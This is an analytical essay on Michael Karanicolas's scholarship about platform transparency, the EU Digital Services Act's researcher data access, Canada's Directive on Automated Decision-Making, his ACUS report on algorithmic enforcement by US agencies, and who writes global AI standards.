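This question comes from Zauderer, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. It allows the government to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Moody therefore left room for compelled disclosure. It did not rule on the two laws' broader reporting duties, such as publishing moderation statistics.

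Two months later, in X Corp. v. Bonta, a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on contested subjects. California settled the case in 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions.

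The editor's request falls between these cases. An error rate is a number, but the company has to define hate speech before it can count its mistakes. A law that covered only figures a company already keeps under its own definitions would be more likely to survive in court than California's, since the state would not choose the categories. A platform could still argue that letting outsiders read its moderation records would burden its editorial choices. The volume of requests would matter too, so fees and limits on searches might help the law withstand a challenge as well as keep it affordable.

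In January 2025, Harvard's Shorenstein Center published a call for a legally required version of such a system. Companies would have to publish certain categories of information, and researchers, journalists and policymakers could submit requests that fit predefined public-interest categories. If a company refused, requesters could sue. Karanicolas would let any member of the public submit requests. The Shorenstein plan would give requesters an enforceable claim, which his board could not guarantee, but it relies on lawsuits, which he and Kwoka found too slow and expensive under FOIA. Its predefined categories would limit frivolous requests, though they might exclude questions that nobody had anticipated.

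### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has made platform data available by law, but mainly to researchers. Its Digital Services Act provides two routes to data from the largest platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of them, Article 40(12), covers data that is already publicly accessible. Platforms comply by permitting scraping, supplying data on request or running research interfaces, according to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026). The paper proposes a more demanding standard, which is all the data that a platform delivers to its users as they use it.

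In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators, who check their independence, data security and whether they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way to provide the data. Because regulators vet each applicant, researchers can obtain personal data that a platform could not release to the public. Karanicolas's procedure would be open to people without an academic post, and it could cover records about how a company makes decisions as well as data for research.

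The Act already requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation for each official EU language. A reader in Estonia can therefore look up a version of what the Burmese editor wants without filing a request. The Act has no such requirement for Burmese, and it would be hard to qualify a study confined to Myanmar as research on risks in the EU. A collection from the Institute of Network Cultures (2026) grew out of a workshop where participants debated this kind of imbalance, in which rules on data access favour some regions and institutions over others.

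## Government use of AI and who sets AI standards

People subject to an automated government decision may know as little about the software as users know about a platform's moderation system. In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, Karanicolas (2019) observed that governments had been adopting such software quietly, with little public discussion of how to use it responsibly. The paper assesses Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, issued to federal departments that April. Parliament did not enact the Directive.

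### Canada's Directive

Before a department puts an automated system into use, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's likely effects, and publish the results. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, and the department's duties grow with the level. Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, includes these requirements:

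| Level | Impact of the decision | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | Moderate, short-term and likely reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide | None |
| III | High, ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

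Above level I, departments must also tell people beforehand that software will take part in the decision. A department can publish a general explanation of common results for the least serious decisions, but for more serious ones it must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

Karanicolas called the transparency rules a "game-changer" for public debate. A published assessment lets outsiders learn that a system exists and how the department rates its effects, which was hard to discover before. But he wanted the Directive to cover more systems and to include a specific complaints procedure, so that individuals and communities would have a formal way to report biased or otherwise faulty results.

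The government has since widened the Directive's scope. An internal review had warned that the Directive missed hiring, promotion and algorithms that only select information for human decision-makers, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust*. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) added hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. Karanicolas's 2024 report for ACUS still described personnel management as outside the rules. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last modified in June 2025, the Directive applies to about 97 institutions and covers even software that only summarises a file for the officer who decides. But the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, so the Directive does not cover automated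 tax audits.

His request for a complaints procedure has had less effect. The 2023 text requires departments to tell people about "any applicable recourse options" for challenging a decision. This helps someone who wants to overturn the refusal of a benefit, but it does little for a community group that suspects the software treats its members worse than others and has no decision of its own to appeal.

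The Treasury Board's staff began a fourth review of the Directive in 2024 and planned to publish the result in late spring 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Directive will matter more as departments automate. The government plans to spend $1 billion on adopting AI while it cuts the public service by 10 percent by 2029, according to Pringle (2026) in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. It is also moving some of the Secretariat's functions to a new agency, Digital Transformation Canada, according to Governance Matters (2026) in *Implementing AI in Government*. If responsibility for the Directive moved there too, the agency charged with spreading automation would also supervise it.

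### The ACUS report

ACUS commissioned Karanicolas to study how US agencies use algorithms in regulatory enforcement, which means detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws they administer. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) draws on a year of consultation with experts in AI and administrative law. Karanicolas also spoke with state and federal employees and discussed early findings with audiences at Yale, UCLA and the University of California's Sacramento centre. He uses cases documented by others to argue how agencies should govern AI, and did not test any system or measure its effects.

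A 2020 study for ACUS found 157 uses of AI across 64 agencies, and a government survey two years later found more than 1,200, although the second figure included planned uses. The Securities and Exchange Commission has one tool that flags suspicious company filings and another that looks for insider trading. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with the University of Chicago on a trial tool for choosing which facilities to inspect under a federal hazardous-waste law. According to the EPA's own inventory of AI projects, the tool improved detection of violations by 47 percent.

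If inspectors had been finding violations at 20 of every 100 facilities they visited, a 47 percent improvement would raise that to about 29. That is a large gain for the same number of visits, but inspectors would still learn nothing about the facilities the tool didn't select. Karanicolas describes a similar problem with software that advises on bail. A court finds out when a defendant it released commits another crime, but never whether a defendant it jailed would have done so. A tool trained on such records can appear more accurate than it is.

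### Disclosure and public influence

In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, told them to publish their uses of AI and identify those that affected people's rights or safety. Karanicolas welcomed this but argued that transparency is only a precondition for accountability, because people also need a way to change what the agency does.

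In Arkansas, for example, software that allocated home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, drastically cut services for housebound patients. The patients could tell the results were wrong, but officials and the software's designers insisted it was working as intended. The patients' complaints achieved little until legal-aid lawyers sued. More disclosure might have helped the patients, but they already knew about the errors and could not make anyone correct them.

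Karanicolas wants agencies to consult the public throughout an AI system's life, publish their risk assessments and share some decisions with civil-society groups. He also suggests that an agency should have to review its original risk assessment after a certain number of successful appeals. This rule would serve part of the purpose of the complaints procedure he wanted in Canada, because correcting individual decisions would lead to a check on the whole system.

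Shared decision-making is awkward in enforcement because the people most affected include the companies under investigation. These companies have the resources to attend every meeting and would benefit from learning what triggers an inspection. Karanicolas would let agencies withhold information if disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and the harm outweighed the public interest, much as right-to-information law does. Agencies could also add randomness or complexity to make a system harder to evade, but he points out that this would make the system harder for anyone to interpret.

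### Human review

Many rules on automation require a "human in the loop", an official who reviews the software's output. Karanicolas considers this an unsatisfactory safeguard because people tend to defer to automated recommendations, and because many enforcement decisions involve value judgments with no single right answer to check against.

Careful review can also use up the time that the software was supposed to save. For example, an officer might need 30 minutes to decide a case without the software. If she spends 25 minutes checking the evidence behind its recommendation, she saves only five minutes. Approving the recommendation in two minutes would save 28, but she would hardly have reviewed the case.

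Karanicolas asks agencies to judge how much a system influences the final decision, not only whether a human was involved. Canada's Directive partly fits this approach because it covers software that assists an officer. But its main safeguard at levels III and IV is to have a human make the final decision, which is the kind of protection he distrusts.

His own alternative has the same problem. He suggests that agencies might use AI only as a research tool in the most sensitive roles, but he acknowledges that early research can heavily influence the outcome. For example, an investigator who reads only the documents the software selected may never see the one that clears the suspect.

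### Harms that risk assessments miss

The United States, Canada and the European Union all rely on risk assessment to govern AI. Karanicolas thinks it works best for harms that officials can predict and count. It offers less protection to someone wrongly accused by a generally useful system, and it can miss unexpected harms.

An audit can miss even a foreseeable harm if it measures the wrong thing. According to a 2016 investigation, COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, tended to overestimate the risk for Black defendants and underestimate it for white defendants. The developer had audited the scores' accuracy but had not examined how the errors differed between the groups. If two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally cannot be equally accurate for both and also overestimate and underestimate risk equally often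 for both. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, because a risk assessment cannot calculate the answer.

To illustrate unexpected harms, Karanicolas uses an example from the legal scholar Daniel Farber. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that certain wastes would not affect the environment because they would lie in a sealed repository. It later acknowledged that the risk of a leak was unknown, but in effect treated it as zero. A proposed site then turned out to have fractured bedrock that water could seep through.

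Karanicolas wants agencies to consider worst cases, even unlikely ones, and to assume that a system will spread beyond its first approved use. He also wants compensation for individuals and bans on some uses that affect fundamental rights. The EU's AI Act already bans some government uses, including social credit scores. His advice about worst cases is harder to apply because he does not say how to weigh an unlikely disaster against a likely benefit. An agency that gave unlikely disasters enough weight could reject almost any system, including one run entirely by people.

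Karanicolas is much less concerned about remote risks when the risk is that AI could threaten humanity. He calls this existential risk "supposed" and mentions a widely shared story about a military drone attacking its operator, which turned out to be a thought experiment. One false story is weak evidence about the wider danger, and his scepticism fits poorly with the lesson he draws from the nuclear case.

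Karanicolas wrote in December 2024 that AI systems typically handle borderline cases badly. Newer models are considerably better at them, but his argument about human review does not depend on that weakness, since officials may defer even more readily to software that is usually right.

### Retiring systems that fail

Some government AI projects have not worked. The US Patent and Trademark Office tested a system called Sigma but never deployed it, because it improved efficiency only for users with a background in computer science. Staff at the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid tried a tool for finding unnecessary regulations and complained about the work of checking its many false positives.

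A system is harder to abandon once it has influenced enforcement. Appeals can last for years, and an agency that declares its software unreliable gives everyone with a pending appeal a new argument. Officials may also be reluctant to write off the money they have spent. Karanicolas wants agencies to plan "exit ramps" before they deploy a system, so that they can withdraw it without disrupting their work.

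An exit ramp requires staff who can still do the job without the software, and an agency that has used AI to reduce its staff may no longer have them. Keeping these people is expensive, so Karanicolas's proposal conflicts with one of the main reasons governments automate, which is to save money.

### Whether fewer errors are enough

Karanicolas argues that even if an AI system makes fewer errors or is less biased than the officials it replaces, that "should not be the end of the conversation". If people find its decisions more arbitrary, the agency's loss of legitimacy may outweigh the gain in accuracy. Agencies need legitimacy because they rely on most people to file tax returns and obey rules voluntarily.

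Karanicolas also worries that automation will erode the expertise that justifies giving agencies power. He cites an argument by the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that if contractors' software does the enforcing, Congress could hire the contractors itself and do without the agency.

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, are more worried about the failings of human officials. They think administrators should ask whether a tool does better than people at a specific task. People get tired, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs and are subject to racial bias. Decisions on disability benefits differ markedly from one official to another. Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that machine learning could identify up to 600 percent more water-pollution violators and, when used in bail decisions, reduce jailing by up to 42 percent with no change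 in crime. These are estimates, and an agency might not achieve such results in practice.

Like Karanicolas, Coglianese and Lai tell administrators to plan for public controversy, and he accepts human performance as a useful baseline. They disagree about systems that are more accurate but less trusted. For example, if an agency's officials wrongly penalise 100 of every 1,000 people they investigate, and software would reduce the number to 60, rejecting the software to protect the agency's legitimacy means that 40 more people per 1,000 investigated receive penalties they do not deserve. To justify that, Karanicolas would need to show that the loss of trust does comparable damage, for example by reducing tax compliance, but his report provides no evidence of this.

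His case is stronger if the 60 errors fall mostly on one group, or if nobody can give the people penalised a reason they could contest. Those decisions would be unfair whatever the public thought of them. But an agency ought to know how often its own officials are wrong before it rejects a system that makes fewer mistakes.

Coglianese and Lai also read American law differently from Karanicolas. They find no intrinsic legal barrier to automation and think it could make agencies more accountable, because programmers have to specify an algorithm's goal precisely. Karanicolas replies in effect that courts can set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, and that staff may struggle to defend outputs they cannot explain. Specifying a goal precisely also helps little if the goal is badly chosen, as the COMPAS audits suggest.

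### What ACUS adopted

ACUS published *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* on 17 December 2024, eight days after the date on Karanicolas's report. Its recommendations do not bind agencies. ACUS accepted much of his account of the risks. It asked agencies to consider whether a tool would shift authority from officials to software, whether it might produce unexpected results, and how it would affect the public's view of the agency's fairness.

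ACUS was more specific than Karanicolas about individual protections. It recommended that agencies tell regulated people when an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for action against them, and that agencies set up an effective process for complaints about such tools. Karanicolas's list of recommendations does not include individual notice and covers individual remedies only in general terms.

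ACUS left out Karanicolas's more demanding proposals, including exit ramps, the publication of risk assessments, shared decision-making with civil society and bans on particular uses. He had also called for central oversight with enough independence and power to be effective, citing his work with Kwoka on information commissions. ACUS instead asked the Chief AI Officer Council, which coordinates the agencies' own AI officials, to help them exchange information.

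On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, one of the authorities behind the ACUS recommendation. In April 2025 OMB replaced its 2024 memo with one that put more emphasis on faster adoption. The new memo merged the rights and safety categories into a single category, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal, but OMB dropped its specific requirements on algorithmic discrimination.

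The 2025 memo treats AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A tool like the EPA's might not qualify, because it influences which facilities inspectors visit, but the inspectors determine whether there is a violation. That influence would still count as a risk on Karanicolas's spectrum.

### Who writes the standards

National rules on AI often draw on standards that other governments helped to write. In *Challenging Minority Rule*, Karanicolas argues that the United States, the European Union and China are best placed to shape global AI standards, and that they represent relatively homogenous interests. He approves of efforts to create binding rules but wants people from the Global South, or "Majority World", to have an essential part in developing them. The Schulich School of Law dates the essay to 23 May 2023, about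 a year before the EU adopted its AI Act.

There is good evidence that a few powers dominate AI standard-setting. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7 percent came from Latin America and Africa. Document counts measure influence only roughly, and actual influence may be even more concentrated because companies often apply a large market's rules everywhere to avoid maintaining several versions of a product.

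The claim that the three powers have similar interests is harder to accept, because they disagree about surveillance, free speech and how strictly to regulate companies. But all three clearly have markets large enough that foreign companies will follow their rules to enter, and most poorer countries have no such leverage.

In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, Solow-Niederman (2023) argues that standards reflect the value choices and incentives of the people who write them, which strengthens the case for wider participation. She adds that acknowledging this may make standards less useful as a single best formula to apply everywhere. A more representative group could negotiate a fairer compromise, but some countries might still have good reasons to depart from it.

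Wider participation also depends on who represents the Majority World. Governments often choose the delegates to international bodies, and India's government would be among the most influential. In 2022, Karanicolas accused that government of turning platform moderation against its critics, so he has reason to doubt that giving states more seats would always protect people better. His essay calls for including the perspectives of people, which suggests a role for civil-society groups. These groups would need money and technical training to take part effectively, as he acknowledged about community groups in his ACUS report. The foreign models in that report came from the EU, Canada and Singapore.

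In 2025 Karanicolas also addressed AI in the legal profession. The Schulich School of Law lists two digital or visual works dated 26 February: *AI, Regulation, and the Future of the Legal Profession* and *AI and the Practice of Law*, the second with A. D. Rosborough.
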